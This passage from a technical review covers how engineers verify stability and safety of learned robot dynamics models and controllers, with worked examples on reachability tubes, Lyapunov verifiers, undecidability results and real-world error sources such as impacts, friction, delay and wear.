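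The result removes the offset between two real motions but not the offset between the real motion and the plan. For example, if the model under control is ẋ = −2x and the true system is ẋ = −2x + 0.05, the model's motions converge to zero but all real motions converge to 0.025. The theorem also requires at least as many inputs as state variables, which again excludes torque-controlled arms. In addition, the effect of each input and a limit on the RKHS norm must be known. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated that limit from the simulation model, which they would not have for a real robot.

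### Three ways to compute a tube

The simplest method propagates sets step by step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a box of possible states, calculates a new box that contains every possible next state, and repeats. Engineers also enlarge each box by the model's one-step error bound so that it covers the real robot. Each step takes little computation, about as much as calculating a gradient of the network.

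The boxes become too large because each one contains states that the robot can't reach, and the next step treats those states as possible. Suppose a controller rotates the error by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20 per cent at every step. A box around a rotated square has to be √2 times as wide as the square, so the boxes grow by 13 per cent per step even after the shrinkage. After 20 steps, they are about 12 times their original width, although the true set has shrunk to about 1 per cent of its width. A tube that soon fills the workspace is the typical sign of this problem, but it doesn't show that the robot is unstable. Splitting the first box into smaller ones helps, but halving it along each of twelve axes produces 4,096 boxes.

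A circle would avoid the problem in this example because rotation doesn't change its shape. Fixed-shape tubes generalise this idea. A contraction metric sets the shape of the cross-section, so the planner only has to calculate its size. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) adds such a tube to a racing car's controller, which replans continuously, and reports a manageable increase in computation. Finding the metric beforehand takes most of the computation.

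These tubes are too wide when one metric and one rate have to cover a large region, because the worst state determines their width everywhere. The robot then takes long detours, or the planner finds no route, although a safe one may exist. The planner found no route for Chou's quadrotor with the largest training error.

The third approach optimises the plan and the feedback together. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, approximate the dynamics by a linear system along the current plan. They choose feedback that limits how much each disturbance affects later states, calculate the tube, adjust the plan to keep the tube clear of obstacles, and repeat. They compared all three approaches on a planar quadrotor flying through obstacles for 40 steps. The step-by-step tube diverged after a few steps. The tube from a contraction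 metric forced the quadrotor to take a longer route. The jointly optimised tube had 91 per cent less area than the contraction-metric tube and allowed a more direct route. Part of this advantage comes from certifying only one motion, so each new plan needs a new calculation.

An iteration took 20 milliseconds for the planar quadrotor and 762 milliseconds for a neural-network model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, both shorter than the controller's time step. The method also handled 14 coupled quadrotors with 168 state variables in total, using a powerful graphics processor.

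Its main source of conservatism is the error in the linear approximation, which grows roughly with the square of the tube's width. Suppose that the feedback gives a contraction rate of 2 and the approximation adds an error of 10w² in a tube of radius w. The tube is consistent with its own error if

2w = ε + 10w².

For ε = 0.05, the smallest solution is w = 0.029. Once ε exceeds 0.1, there is no solution, because any wider tube creates more error than the feedback can remove. In practice, the calculated tubes then keep growing or the optimiser finds no feasible plan. The theorem covers only solutions that satisfy all the constraints, so a robot that stops the calculation early has to check that its solution satisfies them before relying on the tube.

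Leaving out the approximation error makes the tube narrower, but the tube is then no longer guaranteed to contain the motion. For the block-pushing model, including the error made the tubes 99 per cent wider on average, and every simulated motion stayed inside. Some motions left the tubes computed without it. Fang and colleagues still do not include the difference between the neural network and the real robot, which an engineer would have to add as a further disturbance. *Pixels to Proofs* does this with a calibrated error set for a planner that uses camera images.

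## Checking a stability proof by computer

A Lyapunov function or contraction metric proves stability only if its inequality holds at every state in a region, and testing states one at a time never covers them all. Engineers can check a simple function by hand, but a program has to check a neural network with thousands of weights. Models that are stable by construction don't need this check.

### Training against counterexamples

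Most methods alternate between training and a search for mistakes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a controller π and a Lyapunov function V, both neural networks, for a system with known equations. Their program then searches for counterexamples, which are states where V rises. It starts from random states and repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that most increases dV/dt, while keeping V within a chosen range. The program adds the counterexamples to the training data, adjusts both networks so that V falls there, and searches again. It stops when it has found no new counterexamples for a set number of rounds.

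If the initial controller is poor, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues therefore begin with a separate training stage that draws states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Uniform sampling would rarely pick states inside it. For a cart balancing a pole, the final estimate filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain.

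A search that finds no violation does not prove that the condition holds, since a violation may occupy a tiny part of the region. The final check needs a verifier, a program that returns a positive answer only if it has shown that the condition holds at every state.

### Solvers and sums of squares

Many studies use a satisfiability solver called dReal for this check. It either proves that the condition holds at every state in the region or reports that, somewhere in the region, the condition fails or comes within a chosen tolerance of failing. It accepts almost any formula, including those with sines and neural network activation functions, but it runs on CPUs and is slow for large networks.

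If the dynamics and V are polynomials, engineers can try to write the rate at which V falls as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² equals x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)². Finding such a sum is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably when the problem is small. But a stable system may have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, even when its equations are quadratic, as *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (2012) points out. Neural networks have an advantage for such systems. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network trained for a stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function and verified on a level set.

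### One verification, step by step

Bound propagation replaces a complicated function with straight lines that lie below or above it. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain in their 2026 tutorial, uses this method to prove that a function F is positive throughout a box of states. F can combine the model, the controller, V and the gradient of V.

The system ẋ = −x + x³ from the first section shows the steps. With V = x², V falls at the rate

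F(x) = 2x² − 2x⁴.

Suppose the box is 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9. Both 2x² and 2x⁴ curve upwards, so any tangent to 2x² lies below its curve, and a chord joining two points on 2x⁴ lies above the curve between them. Subtracting the chord from the tangent gives a straight line below F. A straight line is lowest at one end of the interval, so checking both ends is enough.

No tangent makes this line positive at both ends of the whole box, so the result is undecided and the program splits the box at 0.5. On the left half, the tangent at 0.1 gives F ≥ 0.088x + 0.011. On the right half, the tangent at 0.7 gives F ≥ 0.379 − 0.168x. Both lines are positive on their halves, so V falls at every state in the box.

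Plain interval arithmetic is cruder. It subtracts the largest value of 2x⁴ in a cell from the smallest value of 2x², although the two can't occur at the same x. It needs six cells for this proof if it splits by halving. In a deep network this imprecision builds up from layer to layer, which is why α,β-CROWN carries linear functions from the output back to the input. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input can have either sign, the line that bounds the neuron's output from below may have any slope between 0 and 1. The α in the verifier's name refers to tuning these slopes, and the β to variables it uses when it splits a neuron's input range instead of the box of states.

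A complete run starts with a quick search for counterexamples, continues with one calculation for the whole box, and then splits whatever remains undecided into smaller cells. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once. The run ends when it verifies the condition, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

### Why the check stops at a level set

If the box in the example reached from −1.5 to 1.5, the check would fail, because V rises where |x| is above 1. A smaller box would not be enough in general, since motions can leave through its sides. The proof needs a level set V ≤ c₂, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore check a condition with alternatives at every state of a box around the target:

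V falls at x, or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁.

In the example, c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.81. A cell passes as soon as the bounds prove that one of the alternatives holds throughout the cell, so cells far outside the level set need only a bound on V. If the level set extends beyond the box, the program must also show that motions can't leave the box where the level set crosses its side.

Engineers want the largest c₂ that passes, and they usually find it by running the verifier repeatedly with different values. Li and colleagues (2025) instead adjust c₂ during a single run.

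### The gap around the target

The condition leaves out the states with V < c₁ because V and its rate of change both shrink to zero at the target. At x = 0.0001, V falls at a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can change a number slightly above 1 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so if the calculation involves numbers near 1, the computed sign is unreliable. A trained V may also be nonzero at the target, which makes small violations near it unavoidable. The proof therefore shows that every motion from the larger level set enters the smaller one and stays there, but not that the robot reaches the target.

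*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a quadratic Lyapunov function based on a linear approximation of the dynamics at the target. A formula using a bound on the curvature of the dynamics proves that this function is valid in a small ellipse, and dReal then extends the proof to a larger one. For a version of the van der Pol oscillator, this extension made the ellipse about six times as large. The neural network is used only outside the larger ellipse.

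Rounding can matter away from the target too. If a program computes a lower bound of 10⁻⁹ in 32-bit arithmetic, the true value may be slightly negative. An engineer can require every bound to exceed zero by more than the possible rounding error, or use arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. The robot also has to run the same controller that the program checked. Converting the controller's weights to a less precise format for a small onboard computer produces a different function, which needs its own proof.

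### The largest systems so far

Li and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN was between 40 and 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems that both tools could verify. A program designed for one type of network can be faster still. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) considers Lyapunov functions with a single layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron switches on at a flat boundary in the state space, and these boundaries divide the space into regions where V is linear. V is positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners. The gradient of V is constant within each region, so checking that V falls requires only the largest value of ∇V · f there.

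The table combines tests by Serry and colleagues (first three rows) and Wayment and colleagues (last two). A dash means they report no test.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 402 s | 358 s | – |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 3,491 s | 295 s | – |
| Two-generator power system | 4 | No result in 7 days | Verified, time not given | – |
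| Coupled oscillators, 80 neurons | 4 | – | No result in 2 hours | 1,519 s |
| Ten separate cubic equations, 20 neurons | 10 | – | 740 s | 115 s |

In the first two rows, α,β-CROWN spent most of its time restarting for each new level. Unlike dReal, it ran on a graphics processor.

The ten-variable system is easier than the four-variable ones. Each variable follows ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³ without affecting the others, and V is the sum of their absolute values, so a person can easily see that V falls. This V has only 1,024 regions, compared with 876,655 for the 80-neuron network. After two hours, α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved any of the conditions on that network. On another 80-neuron network, which was not a valid Lyapunov function, the two programs took almost the same time, 1,426 and 1,458 seconds. Hyperlyve returned 574 counterexamples for that network, at least one for each region that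 failed, which could help with retraining.

However, Hyperlyve's result for the decrease condition is weaker than a proof. It looks for the largest value of ∇V · f by sampling each region and climbing from promising samples. This search is certain to find the maximum only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and Wayment and colleagues intend to replace it with a formal method. Hyperlyve also can't yet handle deeper networks or neural-network controllers. The tests left out a small cube around the target because of rounding.

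Some researchers have applied verifiers to robots. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami tested the method in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) on six simulated systems, including a planar quadrotor and a SCARA arm, a factory arm that moves mainly in a horizontal plane. The contraction proof by Harapanahalli and colleagues covered a quadrotor with ten state variables. An arm with six joints has twelve state variables. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* still describes verification in high dimensions as a challenge for both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

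### How the work grows with dimension

The number of cells in an even grid grows exponentially with the dimension, as does the amount of data a Gaussian process needs. With 100 cells along each axis and a million cells checked per second, a proof takes a hundredth of a second in two dimensions (10⁴ cells), more than eleven days in six (10¹² cells), and about 30 billion years in twelve.

Adaptive splitting saves much of this work by using small cells only where the bounds are too loose. In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic needed six cells, and the narrowest were 0.05 wide. An even grid of that width would need 16. α,β-CROWN also chooses which axis to split by multiplying the slope of the linear bound in each variable by the cell's width along that axis and taking the largest product. A variable that hardly affects the condition may never need splitting.

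The number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension if many variables matter. The difficult states may lie along a surface, such as the boundary of the level set. At 100 cells per axis, a surface in six dimensions passes through roughly 10¹⁰ cells.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of cells further. Wei and colleagues use networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, from which they calculate limits on the second and third derivatives. These limits bound how much V can curve within a cell, so larger cells pass the check. Li and colleagues recommend certified training, in which the training loss includes the verifier's own bounds. On a planar quadrotor, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

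Another option is to replace the proof with a statistical estimate. *SCORE* (2026) estimates the worst violation from random searches, using extreme value theory as Knuth and colleagues did for Lipschitz constants. It handled a linear system with 500 state variables, while methods that combined neural networks with satisfiability solvers failed above two. But engineers wouldn't need any of these methods for a linear system. The system ẋ = Ax is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and a computer can check this in polynomial time, as *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) notes. The solvers failed because the networks were hard to analyse.

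### What the hardness results rule out

*On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) proves that deciding whether a nonlinear system with cubic equations converges to its target is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always give the right answer in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the equations. The 2012 paper on ten decision problems left open whether any algorithm could always give the right answer, even with no limit on its running time.

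Two results from autumn 2026 show that no algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves this for Lyapunov stability, which requires only that motions starting close enough to the target stay close to it. The proof converts a simple computer program into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore also decide whether any such program halts, which is impossible. This confirms a conjecture by V. I. Arnold, who asked about such an algorithm in 1976. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for stability that also requires motions to converge to the target. This second result applies to cubic equations in every sufficiently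 high dimension. Both papers come with a version of the main proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

These theorems rule out an algorithm that decides stability for every system, but engineers only need a proof for one system, and they can choose the controller and V so that the proof succeeds. Checking a given V is a separate problem. If the dynamics and V are polynomials, an algorithm based on a theorem by Alfred Tarski can always decide whether the Lyapunov inequalities hold on a region described by polynomials, although it may take impractically long.

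In a homogeneous system, every term of the equations has the same degree. Shevchenko and colleagues explain that if such a system is asymptotically stable, a systematic search will eventually find a certificate. If it isn't, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when to give up. A verifier running out of time therefore does not establish whether the system is stable.

It is also unknown whether the theorems apply to systems with few state variables. Korda's result requires at least five, and the result by Shevchenko and colleagues is for a very large number that they do not calculate. Neither covers a two-joint arm, which has four state variables.

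### From the model to the robot

The program's proof applies to the model, the controller and V as stored in a computer. A verifier would approve the controller u = −2x for the model ẋ = u from the first section, even though the real system moved away from its target under that controller. MIT's *Certified Learning for Control* lists as an open question how much engineers need to know about the real system to construct a certificate.

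If engineers have an error bound, they can include the model error in the proof as a disturbance. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a theorem for models that predict one time step at a time. Let the level set be V ≤ ρ, and let w be the error in the predicted next state. The program checks, for every state in the level set and every permitted w, that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is the fraction by which V shrinks per step and ψ(w) is a limit on how much the error adds. The real system stays in the level set if ψ(w) is never more than κρ.

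Suppose V shrinks by at least a tenth per step under the model, and the level set is V ≤ 1. The state then stays in the set if the model's error adds at most 0.1 to V per step, because the model brings V from 1 down to 0.9 or less. If the error adds only 0.03, V eventually settles at or below about 0.3, where shrinking by a tenth offsets the error.

Dividing this limit by the Lipschitz constant of V gives the largest model error allowed. If V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, an error of r in the next state adds at most 2r to V, so r can be at most 0.05. This error bound must hold throughout the level set under the verified controller, and if it holds with only 95 per cent probability, so does the conclusion about the robot.

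Treating the error as an extra input enlarges the verifier's task. Four state variables and four error components give a box with eight axes. Wei and colleagues avoid this by calculating the worst error with a formula. If the model's velocity is wrong by at most ε(x), they require

∇V · f̂ + ‖∇V‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

at every state outside a small ball around the target, where ω is a positive function. The term ‖∇V‖ε(x) is the margin from the first section, but a program now checks the inequality at every state. Because ε may depend on the state, it can grow away from the training data. Their method can also restrict the error to certain variables. For the elbow joint, the rate of change of the angle is the velocity by definition, so only the acceleration can be wrong. The margin then depends only on how steeply V changes with velocity.

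### Verification in a compressed state space

Sensors can add many more variables to a proof. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, studied a simulated robot that moves on a plane. A neural network steers it using 24 distance readings and the direction of its goal. With the two position coordinates, the system has 26 variables, far too many for a grid.

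An encoder, a neural network trained for this purpose, compresses the 26 variables into two. Several full states can share one compressed state, so the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. A variant of Gaussian process regression provides this set, with an error bound based on an RKHS norm. The program divides the compressed space into cells and computes which cells can follow each cell. It then marks the cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without touching an obstacle. So that a positive result also holds for the full system, the program enlarges the obstacles in the compressed space and counts as goal only compressed states that correspond to full states in the goal.

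Over five trials, computing the transitions between cells took an average of 6,239 seconds, and the program verified about 48 per cent of the compressed space. In a smaller test with six variables and no obstacle, it verified the whole compressed space. An attempt to verify the system directly in six dimensions ran for 3,064 seconds and proved only that the system reaches the goal if it starts at the goal.

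Reed and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99.99 per cent, but only for the conversion of goals, obstacles and boundaries into the compressed space. The guarantee assumes noise-free data, a valid bound on the RKHS norm and enough data to learn a suitable kernel. It also requires knowing which states the system can reach in one step from the region under study.

Compression can also merge safe states with unsafe ones. In the test with the distance sensors, a safe motion and an unsafe one started from the same cell of the compressed space, so the program could not correctly mark the whole cell as safe. The robot was still a favourable case for compression, because in a fixed room its position determines every distance reading. The six angles and six velocities of an arm can vary independently, so compressing them to two numbers would merge many states that behave differently.

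## Errors on real robots that the bounds leave out

A verifier can only check the equations and the error bound that engineers give it. Most of the bounds so far assume that the model error depends only on the recorded state and input, changes gradually between neighbouring states and stays the same over time. They also assume that the controller has access to the true state. These assumptions fail when a real robot hits something, warms up, picks up a load or gets a wrong sensor reading.

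### Impacts and sticking joints

Suppose two small masses are falling towards a hard floor at 1 metre per second, one 1 millimetre higher than the other, and a model predicts each one's velocity one short time step later. Within the step, the lower mass bounces, so its velocity changes from −1 to +0.8 metres per second. The higher one hasn't landed yet and is still falling at about 1 metre per second. A height difference of 0.001 metres has led to a velocity difference of about 1.8 metres per second, so the Lipschitz constant of the one-step map is at least about 1,800 per second.

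A smooth model can't reproduce this jump, so its error changes almost as steeply with height. With a Lipschitz constant of 1,800, the distance argument of Knuth and colleagues allows an error of 18 metres per second at a state 1 centimetre from the nearest measurement. This bound is useless, since even a model that predicts a fall instead of a bounce is wrong by only 1.8 metres per second. To reduce the bound to 0.1 metres per second, engineers would need a measurement within about 0.06 millimetres of every height. Even that bound would be invalid, because the true constant is higher than 1,800. Two drops 0.1 millimetres apart can also end the step on different sides of the bounce, which gives a constant of 18,000, and an instantaneous bounce has no finite Lipschitz constant.

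A shorter time step makes the error less steep away from contact but steeper at contact. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm and colleagues, 2021) shows the increase at contact for a mass that lands without bouncing. The simulation puts the mass exactly at ground level at the end of the step in which it lands, so its speed in that step is the remaining height divided by the step length. The Lipschitz constant of speed with respect to height is therefore 200 per second for a step of 5 milliseconds and 2,000 per second for a step of 0.5 milliseconds.

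Friction causes a similar jump. In a simple model, friction of 5 newton metres holds a resting joint still against any smaller torque and opposes the motion once the joint moves. The friction torque therefore jumps by 10 newton metres when the joint reverses. If friction also drops as the joint starts to move, the joint can alternate between sticking and lurching, which engineers call stick-slip. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) considers a friction model with a jump impractical and describes an alternative that treats the surfaces as tiny bristles. The bristle model is accurate, but its parameters are hard to estimate, and it adds an internal friction state to the joint's angle and velocity.

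In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three physics simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Even after they tuned friction, stiffness and damping to the data, the average position error was between 13.5 and 25.1 per cent of the cube's width, and the average rotation error was between 16.5 and 21.7 degrees. The rotation errors varied widely, partly because the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced and settled on another face. All three simulators struggled with certain tosses, but the researchers found no property that clearly distinguished these from the rest, so an engineer can't simply exclude them from the operating region.

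### Learning contact from data

In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) tested whether stiffness alone makes contact hard to learn. They simulated a cube tumbling on ground of three different stiffnesses and tuned a neural network separately for each. With 5,000 training tosses, the networks for the stiffest ground still predicted long motions worse than the networks for the softest ground did with 50. Increasing the data from 50 to 5,000 tosses cut the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold on the two softer grounds, but less than tenfold on the stiffest.

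Some of this error is unavoidable. Parmar and colleagues also ran the exact simulator from slightly noisy measurements of the cube's state. After one step, its mean squared error was 0.084 on the stiffest ground and 0.003 on the softest. The first figure is only about half of the networks' training error on that ground, so the learning method also contributed. Real contact may be harder to predict, because the cube sank 12 millimetres into even the stiffest simulated ground, while many real objects deform too little to see.

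One solution is to learn a smoother quantity. *ContactNets* learns the distances between bodies and the directions in which contact forces act, then uses the rules of contact to predict the jump. Bianchini and colleagues explain why this can take less data. The usual training loss penalises the difference between predicted and observed velocity. Their loss also allows small violations of the contact rules, such as a force that acts just before the bodies touch. In the falling-mass example, this reduces the critical sensitivity from 200 to 1, and the same error guarantee takes less than a hundredth of the data. However, that guarantee bounds only the average loss, not the loss in every state.

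In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues (2023) dispute that contact needs special treatment. Their graph networks, which contain no assumptions specific to contact, predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered simulators, even with only 8 to 16 training trajectories. Later models also cover whole robots. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) reports stable and accurate simulations over a thousand steps. Its successor, *FlashNeRD* (2026), is more accurate over long motions and up to 55 times faster. A planner using FlashNeRD got a simulated robot onto all six test platforms, but onto only one when it used the earlier model, which allows contact only at fixed points. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses touch sensors on robot hands to correct a simulator's predictions.

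These results are good evidence that networks can learn contact well enough for planning, but they don't restore the error bound. Even a model that places the landing only 0.1 millimetres too high is wrong by 1.8 metres per second for drops that fall within that gap. Bianchini and colleagues propose measuring the error as graph distance, which counts errors in the input as well as the output. The model's error is then only 0.1 millimetres. A planner could use such a bound by treating both the bounce and the continued fall as possible whenever the mass is that close to landing.

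Conformal prediction doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so it can handle impacts that occur in the calibration motions. Rare impacts are a bigger problem because tests can miss them. If a contact occurs in a share r of independent test runs, the chance that N runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied a simulated cart whose model was exact except that it left out a wall. With the wall in its most distant position, 0.24 per cent of random runs touched it, so there was a 79 per cent chance that 99 runs would all miss it. A 95 per cent chance of touching the wall at least once would require 1,247 runs. The planner drove towards a large reward behind the wall and got stuck against the wall in every episode. Only about 2 per cent of the planner's queries to the model were in the region where the tests could reliably have revealed such an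 error.

### Backlash, delay and heat

In the equation f = f̂ + ε, the error depends only on state and input. If something else affects the motion, the same recorded state and input can lead to different results. Backlash, the play between gear teeth, can cause this. When a motor reverses, it has to cross the gap before it moves the joint. With a gap of 0.01 radians and a speed of 0.5 radians per second, this takes 20 milliseconds. If the only sensor is on the motor, two joints with identical readings can respond differently to the same torque because one motor has crossed the gap and the other hasn't.

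Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a controller switches the elbow's torque from +10 to −10 newton metres, the joint's inertia is 1 kilogram metre squared, and the motor responds 20 milliseconds late. A model that ignores the delay gets the acceleration wrong by 20 radians per second squared during that time, so its predicted velocity ends up wrong by 0.4 radians per second. Acosta and colleagues avoided this problem with Cassie, a two-legged robot, by giving their simulators the torques measured at the motors instead of the commanded ones. A planner can't do this, because it has to predict the motion before the motor responds.

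In joints with harmonic drives, temperature and load both change the friction. A small calibration set of 99 ten-second motions takes 16.5 minutes to record if the robot runs them back to back. A set recorded on a cold morning is a poor guide to the same joint's prediction errors in the afternoon. If the joint warms up during calibration, the order of the scores matters, so they are no longer exchangeable.

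Engineers can treat hidden effects as noise, but many of the usual formulas assume that noise is independent from one measurement to the next. A cold joint violates this assumption because it produces similar errors for minutes. Lahr and colleagues' bound for noise with a hard limit doesn't need the assumption, if the limit covers the hidden effect. Engineers can instead add the missing variable to the state. For heat, they could add a temperature estimate from a method such as the one in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026). For a 20-millisecond delay at 100 commands a second, they could add the last two commands. The two commands would give the elbow four state variables instead of two, so a verification grid with 100 cells along each axis would grow from 10,000 cells to 100 million.

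### Wear, loads and wind

Some changes are slow, such as the decline of harmonic drives through wear, which *Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis of Transmission Error in Harmonic Drive Systems* (2023) describes as inevitable. Others are sudden. When an arm with a horizontal forearm picks up 2 kilograms half a metre from the elbow, gravity immediately adds almost 10 newton metres of torque at the elbow. Gusts of wind can change the forces on a drone within a second.

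A Gaussian process can make a wrong prediction with a small standard deviation σ after such a change, because σ doesn't depend on the measured values. Suppose a joint's unmodelled acceleration was 0.5 in 100 measurements and is 0.7 in the ten measurements since a change, all at the same input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, the process predicts 0.52 with σ = 0.0095, so the error is 0.18, or 19σ. With a norm bound of B = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula for β gives 14.3, so the theoretical bound βσ is 0.14, which is still smaller than the error. If engineers keep only the last ten measurements, the prediction is correct, but the bound widens to 0.44.

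Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove a bound for this situation. They assume that the dynamics change only between episodes and add a drift term to the usual bound:

|f_n(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + ξ · (total change in the dynamics since the oldest retained data).

The change is measured by its RKHS norm. The factor ξ grows with the number of retained episodes, so discarding old data reduces both parts of the drift term but increases σ.

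The theorem explains the trade-off but is far too loose to provide a margin. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an information gain of 10 and data from ten episodes, ξ is about 2,000. If the dynamics change by a norm of 0.001 per episode, the drift term is 20, although the dynamics can change by at most 0.01 in total at any input. An engineer would also need to know the rate of change in advance.

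The method itself worked well in experiments with two versions, one that empties the dataset at regular intervals and one that keeps a sliding window of recent episodes. In a simulated pendulum task, Iten and colleagues gradually halved the maximum torque, starting at the tenth episode. Both versions recovered, while a controller that learned from all past data kept losing reward at a steady rate. They also tested a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park, and began to reduce its maximum throttle after 14 episodes. After 30 episodes, the version with resets parked successfully, while the controller that kept all past data failed.

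These tests measured reward, not safety. The algorithm deliberately explores states where the model is uncertain, and for high-dimensional systems it uses neural networks instead of the Gaussian process in the theorem. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work. A reset would leave the model with no data at first, so a safety-critical robot would need another safe controller until it had collected enough.

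### Wrong state estimates

Even a perfect model makes wrong predictions from a wrong starting state. Acosta and colleagues saw this when they compared simulators with 22 recorded jumps by the robot Cassie. The estimated height of the robot's body was inaccurate, so they adjusted it to make the feet touch the ground at the moment of impact. The largest correction was 2 centimetres, which they equate to about 20 per cent of the simulators' total error. At a landing speed of 1 metre per second, 2 centimetres would change the time of impact by 20 milliseconds, a large part of the 50 milliseconds they compared.

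Velocity estimates can be worse, because robots often calculate them from successive positions. At 148 readings a second, the rate in the cube data, two position errors of 0.1 millimetres in opposite directions produce a velocity error of 0.03 metres per second.

If the sensing error has a known limit, the controller can include that limit in its margin. The elbow near its mechanical stop had to keep its speed below 2h − 0.5, where h is the remaining angle. If the measured angle may be wrong by up to 0.05 radians, the controller has to use h − 0.05 in place of h. The commanded speed then reaches zero at a measured distance of 0.30 radians from the stop instead of 0.25.

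### Noticing that a bound has failed

A monitor can check each command before the robot executes it and reject any that would take the tube outside the trusted domain or into states where σ is large. This check detects unfamiliar states, but it misses hidden changes such as heat or wear in a joint whose angle and velocity are familiar.

The monitor can also compare each prediction with the motion that follows. Suppose the elbow accepts velocity commands, the error bound is 0.5 radians per second, and the robot measures its angle every 10 milliseconds. If the bound holds, the predicted and real angles differ by at most 0.005 radians after one interval. Sensor errors of up to 0.001 radians in each reading can add 0.002. An alarm set to go off above 0.007 radians therefore stays silent while the bound holds, but it may miss an error of up to 0.9 radians per second. Comparing the angles over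 100 milliseconds reduces the largest error it can miss to 0.54 radians per second, but the alarm comes later.

This check works well for wear and heat, because small errors appear well before large ones. It is less useful for an impact, which may be over before the next reading. The threshold for stopping the robot also has to allow for the misses that the guarantee permits. If a bound holds for 95 per cent of ten-second motions, a monitor that stops the robot at every miss may stop it 18 times an hour on average, even when nothing has changed.

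### Handing over to a backup controller

An alarm helps only if the robot can still recover. Suppose the elbow is moving towards its stop at 1 radian per second and can decelerate at 5 radians per second squared. It needs 0.1 radians to brake, plus 0.05 if the monitor takes 50 milliseconds to react. An unexpected load that halves the braking rate increases the total stopping distance from 0.15 to 0.25 radians. The load that triggers the alarm therefore also makes the backup, braking, less effective. Recovery is harder for a drone, because it can't just cut its motors.

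*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that checks whether the robot could recover after each command from the learned controller before executing it. The method starts with a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. A Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately after the learned command. The predictions are ellipsoids that should contain the real state with high probability. If they all lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the backup's set, the robot executes the learned command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

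At the end of training, this shield kept the robot safe in every test on ten simulated tasks, while the proven lower bounds on the probability of safety ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Two standard learning methods without a shield had safety rates of 0.90 to 1 and 0 to 1, depending on the task. But the shield allowed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was accurate, which is when a real robot would need it most. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables, the robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted.

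The proof assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which excludes instantaneous impacts, and that the Gaussian process is well calibrated. The proof also assumes that a backup controller and its safe set are already available. For Hopper, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics. To do the same for a real robot, engineers would need a reliable model of it before they started.

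The ellipsoids are also too small, because their width is taken from the normal distribution of a single variable. In the cart-and-pole task, which has four state variables, an ellipsoid of that width misses the state with a probability of about 0.0011, not the intended 0.00001. The intended figure is correct for a single flat boundary, but the chances of failure add up over several boundaries and many prediction steps.

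### Recalibrating while the robot moves

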